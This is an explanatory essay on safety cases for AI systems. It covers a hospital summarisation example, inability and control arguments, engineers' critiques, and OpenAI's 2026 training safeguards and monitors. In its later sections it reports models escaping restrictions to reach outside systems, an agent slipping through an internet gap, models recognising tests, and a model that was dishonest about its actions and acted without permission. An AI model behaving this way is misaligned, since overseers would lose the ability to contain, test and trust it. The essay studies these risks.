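Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offer templates for safety cases that deal with these problems. One is for systems whose hazards are discovered only during testing. It uses three kinds of argument to support its main claim, that the system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls.

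Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' records for doctors. Its main claim might be: "The assistant is safe for summarising the written records of adults on the general wards, provided that it can only read the records and a separate program displays each patient's allergy list." The supporting arguments could be:

1. **Controls.** If the assistant has no way of writing to the prescribing system, it cannot order a drug. Engineers inspect the access settings and try to get round them. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it survives an update.
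2. **Causes of known failures.** Testers find that summaries of long records omit some allergies that nurses mentioned only in their notes. The model may lose track of long texts, it may not recognise brand names, or the surrounding software may cut off the last pages. The testers try each explanation separately, find that the software is at fault, correct it and repeat the test.
3. **Remaining risk.** Specialists then compare 3,000 new summaries with the full records and find no missing allergy. They can claim with 95% confidence that the assistant omits an allergy in fewer than one summary in 1,000.

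If the hospital produces 500 summaries a day, the third result still allows one omission every two days. The separate allergy list should catch some of these, but not allergies recorded only in a nurse's notes, which are the kind the testers found missing.

When the provider releases a new model, the second and third arguments lose much of their support. Checking another 3,000 summaries would take 500 hours if a specialist needed ten minutes for each. The hospital may prefer to run the old and new models on a few hundred records and accept the new one if it does no worse. Lee and colleagues call this a marginal safety claim and allow it where nobody can measure safety in absolute terms.

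Comparing each new version of a model only with the previous one can hide a gradual decline. If each version makes 10% more errors than the last, and the test cannot detect a difference that small, the error rate after 12 updates will be 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times the original. Comparing every new version with the first would make the decline easier to notice.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies collected in August 2025 and found that authors often argue that a system is no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. Many studies also set no standard for the evidence, such as how recent or independent it must be. At most a tenth connect their claims to monitoring after deployment and to decisions about what to do if something goes wrong. The hospital therefore has little published guidance on the updates that worry it most.

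A short example in *A Structured Approach* shows how easily a safety case can claim too much. An imaginary document-evaluation system has an approved risk classification, passes its fairness and robustness tests with over 95% success, restricts who can change its settings, and logs incidents within 24 hours. The paper concludes that the system is acceptable and safe because it passes all four layers. This follows only if somebody has shown that the four layers are sufficient for the intended use. They might be sufficient for sorting applications in an office, but a 5% failure rate and a day's delay in logging incidents would be dangerous on a hospital ward. The example is meant only to illustrate a form of reasoning, and the paper's longer case study concerns a government system for evaluating tenders.

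### Arguments about the whole model

The developer of a frontier model cannot write a separate safety case for every hospital and office. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, instead asks frontier developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the systems pose no unacceptable risk. Its definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that build products on these models, so a company supplying such a product to a hospital would have to write its own case.

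Lee and colleagues distinguish two main arguments about dangerous abilities. In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause serious harm, however people use or modify it. In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause serious harm but claims that restrictions prevent it. A control argument also needs evidence that nobody will remove the restrictions or steal the model's weights.

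Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from nuclear power to show why an inability argument is attractive. A civil reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. This is a much stronger argument than saying that the core contains enough but an explosion is very unlikely. However, engineers can measure fissile material, while a developer has to infer a model's inability from failed attempts to make it do something. Someone with better instructions or tools may later succeed. As models improve, a developer may have to replace an inability argument with a control argument.

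Early worked examples follow both approaches. According to Lee and colleagues, Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Clymer and colleagues built a case for the safeguards against misuse of a language model. Their evidence includes plans for responding to an attack, threat models that describe who might attack and how, and red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about frontier safety cases as "nascent".

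### Objections from safety engineers

In November 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute held a conference on company and government frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models. Bloomfield and Rushby said there that these frameworks lacked much of the safety work that engineers do for aircraft and power stations.

Bloomfield and Rushby thought the frameworks defined the system too narrowly. A safety engineer studying a chatbot would include the people who use it, many of them untrained, and the unusual purposes they find for it, as well as the network that distributes updates. Bloomfield and Rushby gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024. A similar mistake at an AI provider could affect thousands of customers at once, even if the model had done well in its tests.

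Bloomfield and Rushby also criticized the hazard analysis. The commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul that year concentrated on extreme harm from malicious users of future systems, and nobody had explained how these hazards were selected. Bloomfield and Rushby wanted equal attention to faults inside the system, such as false statements that a model presents as fact, and to small harms repeated on a vast scale. If 10,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers is below about three in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day could still give about 30,000 harmful answers.

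Bloomfield and Rushby also considered the methods of assurance weak. Red teaming can reveal a weakness, but the attacks that testers try are not a random sample of those the model will face, so the formula for failure-free testing doesn't apply. Developers usually respond to a weakness by fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights through further training, so the safeguard is inside the component in doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby compared relying on it to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They favored adding a well-assured guard or an independently developed second system, but none of the frameworks they had examined mentioned such designs.

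Bloomfield and Rushby were only a little more satisfied with "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal to combine a mathematical safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. This covers three of the eight steps and leaves out hazard analysis, the validation of requirements and the overall assurance case. Experience in aviation suggests that serious mistakes occur in the omitted steps. They acknowledge that the proposal may include these steps implicitly, but they want engineers to address each one explicitly.

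Frontier developers can reasonably reply that they don't know all the uses of a model, and that its abilities may change with further training or new tools. This gives them some reason to start from the worst cases, as nuclear engineers do when they design a power station to withstand the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the traditional process is hard to apply to foundation models, and that considering the worst case is a plausible approach.

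Safeguards against a language model's most severe hazards do not necessarily prevent lesser ones. A model that refuses to help build a weapon may still get a drug dose wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that developers choose several representative applications and take each through all eight steps. This would not cover every use, but it would show whether the proposed methods can assure even one.

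### When training itself is hazardous

Developers know the environment in which they train a model, because they choose the computers, the network connections and the tools. They can therefore carry out a hazard analysis of that environment, even if they cannot predict every ability the model will acquire. On more than one occasion in 2026, models that companies were training or testing got past their restrictions and reached outside systems. After one of these incidents, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

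On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which stated that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation may fall short of a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that new abilities make it hard to achieve the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

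The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gave details of the guidelines in Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"). The documentation has to cover how training discourages unwanted behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the run. The procedure is then:

- A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
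- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company immediately starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissenting report is a sensible precaution against the kind of bias found in the Nimrod safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar method, in which anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of an argument. Whoever wrote the argument must then refute the doubt or accept it as a remaining risk.

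However, the dissenter and the senior reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model. After Piper Alpha, operators had to submit their safety cases to an outside regulator. OpenAI's guidelines give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the documentation, but the company's own leaders hold the veto. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he did not know whether the plan would be enough, but thought implementing it fully would be a great improvement. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

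By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also said it believed frontier training should take place without live internet access, and that it used teams of its strongest models to try to break out of the research system.

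These measures address some of Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism because they put several barriers outside the model. Cutting a computer cluster off from the internet is a simple guard that engineers can check without understanding the model's weights, though they have to check every connection. Mowshowitz's post quotes a report that an OpenAI agent had queried a public chatbot through a gap in the company's internet restrictions.

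Monitoring provides weaker protection than a guard like Elektra's safety bag, because a model may act before anyone responds. Under the rules that OpenAI announced in August, the system was meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The activity could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection, even if both time limits were met.

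The monitors are also complex. They include classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity and automated investigators that examine its actions and reasoning. OpenAI expected that AI models would soon do most security work, including defending against other models. Because these monitors are less simple than an ordinary guard, OpenAI would have to show why they should be trusted more than the models they monitor.

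Testing also has a new weakness, because a model may recognise that it is in a test and adjust its behaviour. Bu reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking this. The networks in ACAS Xu could not recognise a test, since they received only distances, angles and speeds. If a model behaves differently in tests, even millions of trials without failure may be little evidence of how it will behave in use. OpenAI also tries to measure how reliably its monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

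OpenAI abandoned the planned release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what it found in tests. According to the report quoted by Mowshowitz, the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Evidence from tests could therefore stop a release, but a hospital still could not learn from a safety case for training whether the finished model leaves allergies out of its summaries.

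### What "AI safety" covers

People who work on the hospital's problem and people who work on containing a frontier model both call their work AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to a growing tendency to equate the term with existential risk, the danger that advanced AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They argue that this narrow meaning may exclude researchers who approach safety in other ways, mislead the public about the field, and lead people who reject the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general.

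Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two publication databases in November 2023 to find out what AI safety researchers had studied. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations, and kept 383 after reading. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled examples or corrupted images. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included arguments about superintelligent systems escaping human control. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on safe technology, though they also want research on existential risk to continue.

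The review shows that researchers have worked on many practical problems, but it cannot establish what most people mean by AI safety. The search terms included "robust" as well as "safe", so they would pick up a paper on noisy images that never used the phrase "AI safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they omitted online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. They also excluded papers whose results applied only to a very particular domain, which probably removed some work on aircraft and railways that would have supported their view of the field's history.

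People also confuse safety with security. Bloomfield and Rushby define safety by the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security by the harm its surroundings may do to the system. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), explains that Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both. English has separate words, but institutions can still shift their focus from one to the other. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised national security and criminal misuse.

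Zhao gives the example of a driverless car whose safety case claims that the developers have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker installs a false software update that changes the threshold at which the car recognises objects. The attack is a security problem, but it defeats the safety claim. If reviewers ask only whether the hazard analysis covers faults and mistakes, they may never ask for evidence that the car rejects false updates.
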